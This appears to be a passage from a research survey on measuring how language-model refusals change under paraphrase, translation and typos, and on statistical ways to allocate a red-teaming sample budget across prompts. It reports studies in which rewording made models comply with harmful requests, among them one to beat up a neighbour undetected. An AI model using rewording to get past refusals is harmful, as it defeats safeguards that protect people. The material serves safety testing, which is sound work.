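A flip between two versions of a prompt counts as wording instability only if both versions ask for the same thing. If the new version asks for something milder, the model may be right to answer it. David and colleagues therefore separate whether an edit preserves intent (a human reader would see the same request in both versions) from whether it preserves behaviour (the model gives the same response to both). Testers need to check intent without looking at the responses, or they may discard the flips they are looking for.

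*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) sorts rewordings into three levels. Level 1 changes the words but keeps every entity, event and action in the text. Level 2 may drop one of these, and level 3 may drop any number. A tester measuring wording instability should use only level 1, because levels 2 and 3 change the request.

Automatic checks are often looser than that. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) collected 2,000 harmless prompts that look risky and generated five paraphrases of each. They used a model to turn the sentences into vectors and kept a paraphrase only if its cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.60. Two requests for different things can pass that test if they are on the same subject.

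Zhou and colleagues used a language model to check whether each reworded request kept the intent of the original. The model classified 91.9% of the paraphrases as keeping it, but only 82.4% of the versions phrased as indirect or hypothetical questions. Excluding the versions that failed this check hardly changed the results. However, the same model also labelled the responses, so one error in interpreting a request could affect both the check and the labels.

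Even a close paraphrase can soften a request. In one pair from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the original prompt is about how to beat up a neighbour without getting caught, and the rewrite is about how to "physically confront" the neighbour and avoid detection. "Physically confront" might mean no more than an argument.

### Each wording has its own failure rate

A failure rate belongs to one exact text, so each wording v of a request has its own rate, p_v. Suppose a tester picks a wording at random and runs it once. If the average rate over all wordings is p̄, the variance of the pass-or-fail label is p̄(1 − p̄), and it splits into two parts:

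p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of p_v between wordings + average of p_v(1 − p_v)

The last term is the variation within wordings, which comes from repeat instability. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of benchmark scores in the same way, with questions in place of wordings.

Two invented requests show why the split matters. Each has ten wordings and an average failure rate of 0.5:

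| | Request A: all ten wordings fail half the time | Request B: five wordings never fail, five always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between wordings | 0 | 0.25 |
| Variation within wordings | 0.25 | 0 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If a tester runs every wording once, both requests will probably produce about five failures. Running every wording twice tells the requests apart, because the two labels for each wording of request B always agree, while all ten pairs for request A agree only about once in a thousand tries.

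The two requests need different sampling plans. The wording of request A makes no difference, so the tester can repeat any one version, and only repeats will show that its failure rate is 0.5. For request B, one run gives a wording's exact failure rate, so the tester should use each run to try a new wording.

Suppose the tester can collect 20 responses and wants to estimate the average over a large pool of similar wordings. For request A, the standard error is about 0.11 however the tester divides the responses among wordings. For request B, it is about 0.11 with 20 wordings run once each, but 0.35 with two wordings run ten times each.

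The plan matters even more for finding a failure. Five runs of any wording of request A will produce at least one failure 97% of the time, but a tester who starts with a safe wording of request B could run it any number of times without seeing a failure.

The evaluator also has to decide which rate to compare with the threshold when classifying requests. If the threshold applies to the average across a request's wordings, a dangerous wording can go unnoticed among safe ones. If it applies to the worst wording, the result depends on how many wordings the evaluator tries.

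Real requests can come close to request B. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) asked models to recommend local services in several wordings. The models never refused the wording that asked for a list. They refused two others, which asked for advice or about trust, 64% to 84% of the time when the question was about doctors or nursing homes. The average refusal rates, 31% for doctors and 40% for nursing homes, don't match the rates for either kind of wording. Part of the difference may reflect the meaning, since asking for a list is arguably not the same as asking whom to trust.

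*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that look at images of a robot and score its progress on a task. On average, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.09 over ten runs of the same instruction and 0.52 across paraphrases. The variance across paraphrases was therefore about 33 times the variance across reruns.

The relative effects of changing the prompt and resampling the same prompt can also depend on what the tester measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences between prompts explained 36% of the variance in how original the models' ideas were, and repeat sampling explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the shares were 4% and 34%. A tester therefore can't assume that the shares for one kind of score also hold for refusals.

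A study that runs each wording only once cannot separate the effect of wording from run-to-run variation. *Brittlebench* (2026) ran each variant once, so it treats its estimate of the effect of wording as an upper bound that includes both.

### How often rewording changes a refusal

Three recent studies reworded harmful requests and recorded how the models responded, but only one of them sampled every wording repeatedly:

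| Study | Models | Rewordings per request | Main result | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 | 4 | 5.4% to 13.0% of requests failed only when reworded | Original wording only, on two models |
| *Prompt Injection Evaluations* | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o | 25 | 28% to 32% of refused prompts failed at least once when reworded | None reported |
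| *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* | Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4, Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | Rewording changed failure rates by several orders of magnitude | Every wording |

Zhou and colleagues compared the original wording of 370 requests with a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Rewording made little difference to the average failure rate. Only six of the 20 comparisons between an original and a reworded set were statistically significant. Five of those showed fewer failures after rewording, and the sixth showed GPT-4o-mini's failure rate rising from 7.6% to 13.5% in Chinese.

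Different requests failed in different wordings, however, so the original wording missed many of the requests that could fail:

| Model | Failed in the original wording | Failed in the worst single wording | Failed in at least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
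| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

For most of these models, the original wording alone would have been enough to estimate an average reasonably well, but testing several wordings would have found more failures. On average, a single wording found 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five wordings, and three wordings found 85%. These percentages cover only those five wordings, and others might expose more requests that fail.

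A request has more chances to fail with five responses than with one, so some of the extra failures could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues checked this on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 with the repeated runs of the original wording described earlier, and found no new failures. The rewording therefore probably caused the new failures on those two models (9.2% and 6.2% of requests, respectively). They did not run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap, and they ran each reworded version only once per model.

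Most people would also not call a Chinese translation a slight change, and three of the four rewordings relied on the same translation software. Several ordinary English paraphrases would have given stronger evidence about small changes.

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* began with about 65 prompts that each model had refused. GPT-4o then complied, at least partly, with 4.4% of the reworded prompts and GPT-4.1 with 5.3%. A person read and labelled the responses, which avoids the errors of an automatic judge. But selecting prompts that the model had refused may have included some that it refused only by chance. Rerunning the original prompts would have shown how many failures occur without any change in wording. Some of the rewordings also changed how much detail the prompt asked for, so they were not strictly the same request.

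*Estimating Tail Risks* avoids the problem of single runs by estimating a failure rate, the probability of a harmful response, for every wording. The language model Grok-3 wrote 25 rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests. The researchers used a statistical method that can measure very low rates without tens of thousands of runs. Phi-4's failure rate on one request about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst rewrite.

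The researchers confirmed the pattern with ordinary sampling on 100 of the requests. They ran the original and the rewrite with the highest estimated rate 100 times each, and counted the requests that produced at least one harmful response:

| Model | Original wording | Worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17% | 64% |

Both columns use the same number of runs, so extra chances to fail cannot explain the difference. However, a typical rewrite would produce fewer failures than the worst of the 25. Forecasting failures in deployment would require weighting each wording by how often users choose it, which the experiment did not measure.

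Typing mistakes can also change whether a model refuses. David and colleagues give examples from Llama 3.1 8B. In one, a few mistakes near the end of a harmful request left the response essentially unchanged, but in another, the mistakes were spread throughout the request and the model complied. These individual examples do not show how often this happens.

Rewording does not always have a measurable effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 questions about what to protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain. Paraphrasing caused no statistically reliable change in how often four models put the dog, or its equivalent, first. These are averages, so individual answers could still have flipped in opposite directions. The questions also gave the models no reason to refuse.

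Larger models are not necessarily less sensitive to wording. In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave models 100 paraphrases of each question in a set of personality tests. Paraphrasing significantly increased the variation in answers among models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not among smaller ones. The larger group had only four models, and personality tests are very different from harmful requests.

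### Does a flip predict failures nearby?

A prompt that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers may lie near a boundary between refusal and compliance. If so, a slight change in wording could make compliance more likely, and variants of that prompt would be a good place to look for failures. Testing variants is the closest counterpart to the chess rule, because the tester would move from an unsettled prompt to new ones instead of rerunning the same text.

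A simple model shows when the argument works. Convert each failure rate to log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which is 0 for p = 0.5 and about −6.9 for p = 0.001. Then suppose that each rewording shifts the log-odds by a random amount from a normal distribution centred on zero. The table gives the share of rewordings that would fail more than half the time:

| Failure rate of the original prompt | Small wording effects (standard deviation 2) | Large wording effects (standard deviation 5) |
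|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.03% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 99.97% | 92% |

If wording effects are small, variants of the prompt that fails half the time are far more likely to be dangerous than variants of the prompt that almost never fails. If wording effects are large, they are only about six times as likely to be dangerous. In both cases, the prompt that almost always fails has the most dangerous variants, even though its label hardly ever changes. In this model, a high failure rate predicts failures among a prompt's variants, and a label change is useful only because it shows that the rate is not close to zero.

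There is good evidence that failures cluster in particular requests. If failures in Zhou and colleagues' five wordings had been independent, between 26% and 58% of requests would have failed at least once, depending on the model. The actual figures were 12% to 28%, so the same requests tended to fail in several wordings. The prompts in *Prompt Injection Evaluations* show the same pattern. If every reworded prompt had been equally likely to fail, about 67% of GPT-4o's original prompts and 74% of GPT-4.1's would have had at least one failing variant. The actual figures were 28% and 32%.

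Broadwater and Broadwater came closest to testing whether testers can use this clustering. They also ranked the prompts that had passed all five runs by how many of the 20 prompts most similar in meaning had failed. In the longer test, the top tenth failed at 2.31 times the overall rate for Qwen and 1.82 times for Gemma. The longest prompts failed at 0.82 and 1.64 times the overall rate, so similarity to failed prompts predicted failure more reliably than length did.

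However, the similar prompts could be different requests on the same subject, not just rewordings. A neighbour also counted as a failure whether it had failed once or five times. The result supports looking near known failures, but it does not show whether a prompt with mixed labels is a better guide than one that always fails.

Slightly rewording a stable prompt can also produce a harmful response. In the test of 100 requests from *Estimating Tail Risks*, 89 of the original prompts produced no harmful response in 100 runs on Llama 3.1 8B, but at least 50 of those 89 had a rewrite that produced one. A tester who made variants only of prompts that gave unstable responses would have missed all of these. The researchers had to sample every rewrite to find the worst one, so this does not mean that a few random variants of a stable prompt would usually expose a failure.

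Stable prompts are also far more common. Suppose 70 of 1,000 prompts fail half the time and the other 930 fail once in 1,000 runs. With the large wording effects in the table, rewording every prompt once would give about 35 dangerous variants of the unstable prompts and 78 of the stable ones. A tester who needs a few failures quickly should start with the unstable prompts. But ignoring variants of the stable prompts would make an estimate of the average failure rate over new wordings, or a forecast of failures in public use, too low.

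Flips may also mark requests that are merely ambiguous. Zhou and colleagues applied the same rewordings to 250 harmless prompts and found that 6% to 18% were refused only when reworded. These refusals were about as common as the new failures on harmful requests, although the two sets covered different topics. Rewording therefore seems to affect refusals in general, including mistaken ones.

Anonto and colleagues found that models with similar refusal rates can differ greatly in how consistent their refusals are. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the harmless prompts. By the researchers' measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals conflicted strongly with its acceptance of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The measure combines differences in the models' internal scores and does not directly count switches between refusal and acceptance. The researchers ran each prompt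 once, so they could not separate the effect of wording from chance.

Little evidence suggests that failures on prompts whose responses change with slight rewording are more serious than other failures. Many of the unstable prompts in Larsen's tests were copyright requests, and the rewordings in *Prompt Injection Evaluations* never produced working malware. In that paper, the type of content predicted failure better than the style of rewording did, so a tester worried about severe harm may do better to choose prompts by subject.

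Many apparent flips are not changes in behaviour. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) varied prompts and used software to flag responses that departed from the model's documented behaviour. The software flagged 312 responses, but human reviewers confirmed only 19 (6%). That is a lower share than in Kadadekar's batching experiment, where 17 of 63 (27%) survived review. If a tester gave extra samples to every flagged prompt, most of the samples would go to prompts the software had flagged by mistake.

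Rewording a prompt tends to change the wording of the response too, which makes judge errors more likely. Pinneri and Louizos, in *When Meaning Doesn’t Matter*, found that guard models, which screen text for safety, often give significantly different scores to responses that mean the same thing. A judge with this weakness could give a different verdict even if the model's decision to refuse or comply had not changed.

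The choice of judge can outweigh other sources of error in an average too. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed 141 responses to prompts from a safety benchmark. Differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average, and disagreements over particular responses added 16.7%. Messing reworded the judges' instructions but not the prompts, so the results do not show how much the wording of a request matters. They do suggest that a tester with mixed labels should try another judge before collecting more responses.

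No published study appears to have compared failures near prompts chosen for their instability with failures near prompts chosen at random. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) made a related comparison on 17 models that classify computer code, testing random selection of test cases against 12 methods based on features such as the model's uncertainty. Selecting by uncertainty helped to find errors early, while selecting by features of the model's internal representation of the code was more reliable for estimating accuracy. The results varied considerably between tasks and models.

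These results fit the idea that the best choice of tests depends on the purpose, but they are only indirect evidence about refusals. The experiment found errors in the uncertain cases themselves and did not look for errors in variants of them. A classifier that is unsure of an answer is also, almost by definition, more likely to be wrong, whereas a model can refuse or comply with a harmful request very consistently and still be wrong.

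Researchers could run a first test on Broadwater and Broadwater's data, which include five labels for each of 5,694 prompts. They could divide the prompts into those that always passed, those with mixed labels and those that always failed, then compare the failure rates of each group's nearest neighbours in the longer test. In a fuller experiment, they would write the same number of level 1 paraphrases for each group and for a random sample, run each paraphrase several times, and have people check the failures and rate their severity. If variants of the mixed prompts failed no more often than variants of the prompts that always failed, testers would have no reason to treat flips as a special signal.

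## Dividing a fixed budget among prompts

If a tester knew every prompt's failure rate, they could use the formula for the standard error to find the best way to divide a sampling budget. Nobody knows the rates in advance, but the ideal divisions are worth working out because they differ sharply depending on the tester's purpose. Suppose there are N prompts, prompt i has failure rate p_i and gets n_i runs, and all runs are independent.

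### Estimating the average

The tester estimates each prompt's failure rate from its own runs and then averages the N estimates. The variance of the result, which is the square of its standard error, is

(1/N²) · Σ p_i(1−p_i)/n_i

One more run of prompt i lowers its term in the sum by about p_i(1−p_i)/n_i². If this drop were larger for one prompt than for another, the tester could reduce the error by moving a run from the second prompt to the first. The drops are therefore equal at the best division, which makes n_i proportional to √(p_i(1−p_i)). Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934 for surveys that sample several groups separately.

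The square root keeps the division fairly even. Two runs of a prompt that fails half the time are about 25 times as likely to disagree as two runs of a prompt that fails 1% of the time, but the first prompt should get only about five times as many runs. A tester who is estimating an average should therefore give more runs to prompts whose results flip, but far fewer than if runs were divided in proportion to flip rates.

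A forecast of failures in deployment weights prompt i by its share w_i of real requests. The best n_i is then proportional to w_i√(p_i(1−p_i)), so a common request that fails 1% of the time can need more runs than a rare one that fails half the time. If responses differ in price, the tester should also divide n_i by the square root of the price per response.

### Equal precision on every prompt

Some testers want to report a failure rate for each prompt and keep the largest error small. The standard error for a prompt with failure rate p and n samples is √(p(1−p)/n), which is the same for all prompts if n is proportional to p(1−p). Since p(1−p) is half the chance that two runs of a prompt disagree, these testers should give each prompt samples in proportion to how often its runs disagree.

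*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) applies this division to judges, whose repeated scores vary more for some responses than for others. If the tester knows the variance σ_i² of each response's scores, the ROBIN algorithm sends the next query to the response with the highest σ_i²/n_i, where n_i is the number of queries it has already received. Each query lowers that response's ratio, so the ratios level out and n_i ends up proportional to σ_i².

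The variances are normally unknown, so a second algorithm, ROBIN-HOOD, begins by querying every response equally often. It then follows the same rule with an upper estimate of each variance, which makes it less likely to undersample a response whose first scores happened to be close together.

Saha and colleagues collected 30 scores per response for 1,000 responses, from two small judges and for four qualities such as helpfulness. They simulated the algorithms by drawing from these scores. With GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness scores and 50,000 queries, the largest error was 0.413 under uniform allocation and 0.265 under ROBIN-HOOD. Uniform allocation still had an error of 0.291 with 100,000 queries.

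Saha and colleagues estimate that ROBIN-HOOD needs about half as many queries as uniform allocation. That is a fair middle figure, because ROBIN-HOOD with 50,000 queries beat uniform allocation with 100,000 in four of the eight combinations of judge and quality and did worse in the other four. However, they tuned the length of the opening phase on these same experiments. The version they chose used about 20 queries on each response before adapting. With about 11, the error stopped falling, and by 50,000 queries the advantage over uniform allocation had practically disappeared.

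The method needs a change to handle pass-or-fail labels. ROBIN-HOOD gets its upper estimate by multiplying the observed variance, so the estimate is zero if all the labels in the opening phase agree. A prompt with p = 0.05 produces 20 identical labels 36% of the time and would then get no more runs.

Testers must also choose whether to judge an old response again or generate a new one. If both cost about the same, a new response usually gives a better estimate of p, because it averages out the model's randomness as well as the judge's. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the problem to several judges with different prices and noise levels.

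### Classifying against a threshold

To decide whether a prompt's failure rate p is above a threshold ν, the tester needs a standard error that is small compared with the distance between them. Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to that distance, for 95% confidence, gives

n = 3.84 · p(1−p) / (p−ν)²

With a threshold of 5%, the formula gives these numbers:

| Failure rate | Chance that two runs disagree | Runs needed |
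|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 8% | about 1,500 |
| 0.06 | 11% | about 2,200 |
| 0.10 | 18% | about 140 |
| 0.50 | 50% | about 5 |
| 0.90 | 18% | about 1 |

For this purpose, the flip rate is a poor guide to where samples should go. The prompt that flips most needs only about five runs, while the near-threshold prompt at 0.06 needs over 400 times as many. The prompts at 0.10 and 0.90 flip equally often, but the first needs about 140 runs and the second hardly any.

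The figures are rough. About half the time, the observed rate will by chance be closer to the threshold than p is, making the result inconclusive. A tester who wants a clear answer 80% of the time needs about twice as many runs.

The formula also fails for prompts that almost never fail. If p is zero, it asks for no runs at all, but the tester doesn't know that p is zero and has to rule out every rate above 5%, which takes 59 clean runs for 95% confidence. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2017), in *Asynchronous Parallel Empirical Variance Guided Algorithms for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, derived a measure of difficulty that covers this case:

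p(1−p)/(p−ν)² + 1/|p−ν|

The second term dominates when the labels hardly vary. Zhong and colleagues proved that no method can do better by more than constant and logarithmic factors across problems of the same total difficulty.

They built on Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, who studied how to divide a fixed number of pulls among slot machines to find the ones that pay more than a set amount. Their algorithm needs no advance knowledge of the rates. Translated to prompts, it runs each prompt once and then always picks the one with the lowest value of

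√n · (|observed failure rate − ν| + ε)

The value is low if a prompt has had few runs or its observed rate is close to the threshold. The tester chooses a tolerance, ε. Mistakes on prompts within ε of the threshold don't count, so a prompt almost exactly at the threshold can't use up the whole budget.

Suppose the threshold is 5% and three prompts have had these results:

| Result so far | Value with ε = 0 | Value with ε = 0.02 |
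|---|---|---|
| 5 failures in 10 runs | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| 0 failures in 10 runs | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 6 failures in 100 runs | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Without a tolerance, the algorithm keeps running the prompt with 6 failures in 100. With a tolerance of two percentage points, it switches to the prompt that has never failed. Neither version chooses the prompt whose labels flip most.

### One hundred prompts and 1,000 responses

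In an invented set of 100 prompts, 80 fail 1% of the time, 15 fail half the time and 5 fail 90% of the time. The table compares four ways to divide a budget of 1,000 responses among them, in whole numbers. The threshold column follows the measure from Zhong and colleagues, with at least two runs per prompt.

| | Uniform | Best for the average | Equal precision | Threshold of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
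| Runs per prompt at 1% | 10 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Runs per prompt at 50% | 10 | 29 | 50 | 2 |
| Runs per prompt at 90% | 10 | 17 | 18 | 2 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.0071 | 0.0054 | 0.0070 | 0.0147 |
| Largest standard error on one prompt | 0.158 | 0.093 | 0.071 | 0.354 |

Neyman allocation reduces the standard error of the average by about a quarter. Uniform allocation would need about 1,740 responses to match that. Allocating responses for equal precision gives the coin-flip prompts 50 each, but apart from rounding, the standard error of the average is always the same as under uniform allocation, because lower precision on the stable prompts offsets the gain on the unstable ones.

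Equal precision can also be of little use when failure rates are low. Two runs of a prompt that fails 1% of the time nearly always give an estimate of zero, which is close to the truth, but two runs would usually give zero for a prompt that fails 10% of the time too.

The threshold reverses the order of priority, because the 80 prompts that almost never flip now need the most runs. Even 12 each are far too few, since showing that they are all acceptable would take at least 59 runs each, or 4,720 in total. A tester with 1,000 responses can identify most of the 20 bad prompts but can't show that the other 80 are acceptable.

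Uneven sampling creates a trap for anyone who simply counts failures. The true average failure rate is 12.8%. Under Neyman allocation, the 80 safest prompts get 480 runs, the coin-flip prompts 435 and the worst five 85. Dividing all the failures by all the runs would give, on average,

(480 · 0.01 + 435 · 0.5 + 85 · 0.9) / 1,000 = 29.9%

This figure is more than twice the true rate because the tester deliberately ran the failing prompts more often. The remedy is to calculate each prompt's own failure rate first and then average the rates, so that every prompt counts equally:

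(80 · 0.01 + 15 · 0.5 + 5 · 0.9) / 100 = 12.8%

Equivalently, the tester can weight each failure by 1/n_i. A failure on one of the safest prompts then counts as 1/6, and a failure on a prompt that fails half the time counts as 1/29.

These standard errors leave out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. If the 100 prompts are a random sample from a much larger population of requests, the standard error for that population's average is 0.0258 under uniform allocation, and Neyman allocation barely reduces it, to 0.0254. Running 1,000 different prompts once each would reduce it to 0.0106. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) also finds, for a different statistic, that one response per prompt is best if new prompts require no extra resources.

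Neyman allocation can also be a poor choice when the average is used to make a decision. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) considers a tester who collects labels one at a time until there is enough evidence to decide on a model update. The evidence builds up slowly if the tester rarely labels a prompt that could count heavily against the decision. In one example with two prompts, Neyman allocation labels the prompt that most limits progress about a sixth as often as the other.

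### Learning the failure rates along the way

*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of measuring AI capabilities, sets out the obvious procedure when failure rates are unknown. The tester runs every prompt a few times, estimates each prompt's √(p(1−p)) from the results, and divides the remaining runs in proportion to these estimates.

A prompt whose first labels all agree has an estimated variance of zero, so it gets no more runs. *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes this problem as premature commitment. Its remedy is to draw each prompt's variance at random from the values that are plausible given the results so far, and to allocate runs using those draws. A prompt with few runs then sometimes gets a high variance, and so more runs.

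Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, avoided zero estimates by using the results from all the prompts to estimate how failure rates are spread. If many prompts in the set have mixed results, one with five identical labels probably has some variation too. The method also gives every prompt at least one run in the second stage.

They tested the method on mathematics, science and programming questions, using about 8.7 million stored responses from six models. The table gives the average reduction in the variance of a benchmark score compared with uniform allocation:

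| Average runs per question | Rates known in advance | Estimates from each question alone | Pooled estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 59.3% | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| 16 | 60.1% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| 32 | 60.5% | 8.1% | 27.0% |
| 64 | 60.7% | 8.5% | 33.6% |

Testers therefore can't get most of the theoretical gain with their usual budgets. A 12.8% reduction in variance shrinks the standard error by only 6.6%. But the method was worse than uniform allocation in only one of 107 combinations of model and benchmark, by at most 2.4%.

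Allocating runs in two stages also adds delay, because the second stage can't be planned until the first is complete. Shen and colleagues found that a uniform evaluation of roughly the same precision finished sooner at 8 runs per question, but their method was faster from 16 runs upwards. They didn't test refusals, for which the gain depends on how much failure rates differ between prompts. If every prompt has the same rate, uniform allocation is best.

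Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, showed that in experiments comparing a treatment group with a control group, Neyman allocation based on a small first stage can give a less precise result than groups of equal size. This happens when the groups vary about equally, so there is little to gain, or when the data contain rare extreme values, which make the variance hard to estimate. Rare failures are extreme values in this sense, so a red-team evaluation of a mostly safe model may meet both conditions.

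### When early results decide the number of runs

Weighting every prompt equally doesn't remove all the bias from adaptive allocation. Suppose a prompt fails 10% of the time. The tester runs it five times, stops if there are no failures, and otherwise runs it another 20 times. Dividing the prompt's failures by its total runs then gives an estimate that averages 5.3%, about half the true rate.

The estimate is too low because later runs dilute early results that are too high but don't correct those that are too low. In 59% of cases the first five runs are clean, so the tester records a failure rate of zero and stops. If the first five runs contain unusually many failures, the next 20 dilute them. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) gives this explanation for the effect in people who learn from experience. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and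 colleagues, 2017) proves that the effect occurs under broad conditions whenever higher early results lead to more sampling.

A rule that adds samples when labels flip stops early if the first labels all agree, so it pushes estimates towards 0% or 100%. A prompt with a true failure rate of 90% would come out at about 95%, since five failures in a row also end the sampling. At a true rate of 50%, the upward and downward errors cancel. In the set of 100 prompts, a tester could use half the budget on five runs each and share the rest among prompts with mixed labels, which would get about 25 more runs each. The average failure rate would then come out at about 12.4% instead of 12.8%. The bias would matter more in a set where almost all prompts have low failure rates, because nearly all the errors would make the estimates too low.

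The simplest correction is to estimate the failure rate only from runs that had no influence on the allocation. This wastes the first stage, so Shen and colleagues combine the two stages:

w · (average from the first stage) + (1−w) · (average from the second stage)

Each stage's average gives every prompt equal weight. The combination is unbiased if the tester fixes w before seeing any results and gives every prompt at least one new run. Without that run, prompts with clean first stages would drop out of the second average. Nie and colleagues offer a more general correction for how the data were selected.

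### Counting the prompts above a threshold

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) develops an adaptive rule for classification and tests it on refusals. The rule keeps a probability distribution for each prompt's failure rate. This starts as a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which express the tester's prior beliefs. After k failures in n runs, the parameters become a + k and b + n − k.

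The tester can use this distribution to calculate γ, the probability that the prompt's failure rate is above the threshold. The uncertainty about how many prompts are above the threshold is the sum of γ(1−γ) over all prompts. A prompt adds nothing to this sum when the tester is certain about it, and adds the most when γ is one half. The greedy rule runs the prompt whose next label is expected to reduce the sum most. Like Russell and Wefald's search program, it values a step by its expected effect on the result.

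For example, suppose the threshold is 5% and the starting parameters are 1 and 1, which treat all failure rates as equally likely. A prompt that has passed all five of its runs has a γ of 0.74 and contributes 0.195 to the total uncertainty. One more run is expected to reduce this by 0.008. A prompt that has failed two of its five runs has a γ of 0.998 and contributes only 0.002, so even perfect knowledge of its failure rate would reduce the total by no more than that. The greedy rule therefore gives the next run to the prompt that has passed every time.

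Kher and colleagues tried the rule on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Prompts | What counted as a pass | Saving from the greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 15 | An agent finishes a household task in a text simulation | 43–44% on average |
| GAIA | 27 | An agent answers a question by searching the web | 43–44% on average |
| MT-Bench | 80 | A judge prefers GPT-4o-mini's answer to GPT-4.1 nano's | More than 50% |
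| JailbreakBench | 100 | GPT-4o-mini refuses a harmful request | None at the main threshold |

They generated a pool of responses in advance and replayed each method 1,000 times. They compared the methods with round-robin sampling, which takes the prompts in turn and so amounts to uniform allocation.

The savings depend on which estimate is treated as correct. Kher and colleagues measured how quickly each method approached the estimate that their own model gives with all the stored responses. By that standard, uniform allocation had about three times the greedy rule's error on the two agent benchmarks after 10 runs per prompt. When they compared both methods with a plain count based on the observed pass rates, uniform allocation's error was only 2% higher than the greedy rule's on ALFWorld and 11% higher on GAIA. The plain count is noisy with 20 responses per prompt, so the greedy rule's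 true advantage is unclear.

The JailbreakBench result matters most for red-teaming. The researchers set their threshold on the refusal rate, so a refusal threshold of 0.95 corresponds to a failure threshold of 5%:

| Refusal threshold | Failure threshold | Saving from the greedy rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 54% |
| 0.70 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.60 | 40% | 72% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 84% |

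At a failure threshold of 10%, the greedy rule never reached and held the accuracy that uniform allocation achieved with the full budget.

GPT-4o-mini almost always refused, and 95 of the 100 prompts had an observed failure rate below 5%. By the simple test described above, ruling out a failure rate of 5% takes 59 clean runs, but the full budget was only 50 runs per prompt. Nearly all the prompts therefore stayed undecided throughout, so the greedy rule kept returning to them, much as uniform allocation does. Ruling out 20% takes only 14 clean runs, and ruling out 50% takes five. With those thresholds, the safe prompts were soon settled, and the greedy rule could spend the rest of the budget on the few still in doubt.

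Adaptive allocation therefore helps least when testers want to know whether a mostly safe model stays below a low failure rate on every prompt, which safety testers often do. The prompts that the rule did single out were hard cases. It selected two of them so often that the researchers had to generate 200 more responses for each.

The starting beliefs also strongly affect the estimate at low thresholds. In the adaptive experiments, a and b were both 0.5, which gives a prompt only a 14% chance of being below 5% before any runs. The researchers repeated the test with five pairs of starting parameters. After an average of two runs per prompt on JailbreakBench, the average error in the count differed between the best and worst pairs by about 70 prompts under the greedy rule and by 65 under uniform allocation. The greedy rule had not yet run about half of the prompts by then, so their share of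 the estimate came entirely from the starting beliefs.

### When to stop

An adaptive evaluation also needs a rule for when to stop sampling a prompt, and checking after every run makes it easy to stop on a lucky streak. Suppose a tester clears a prompt as soon as it passes 59 times in a row, no matter how often it failed before, because 59 clean runs rule out a failure rate of 5%. A prompt that fails 5% of the time would have about a 73% chance of being cleared within 500 runs, instead of the intended 5%.

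*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values to avoid this problem. An e-value is a measure of evidence that remains valid however the tester chooses the prompts and whenever the tester stops. A simple version for the 5% threshold starts with a score of 1. Each pass or fail label multiplies the score by the label's probability at a 1% failure rate divided by its probability at a 5% failure rate. A pass therefore multiplies the score by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and a failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.

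If the true failure rate is 5% or more, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check the score after every run and clear the prompt once it reaches 20. This takes 73 clean runs instead of 59, and each failure adds another 39. A prompt that fails 1% of the time needs about 120 runs on average.

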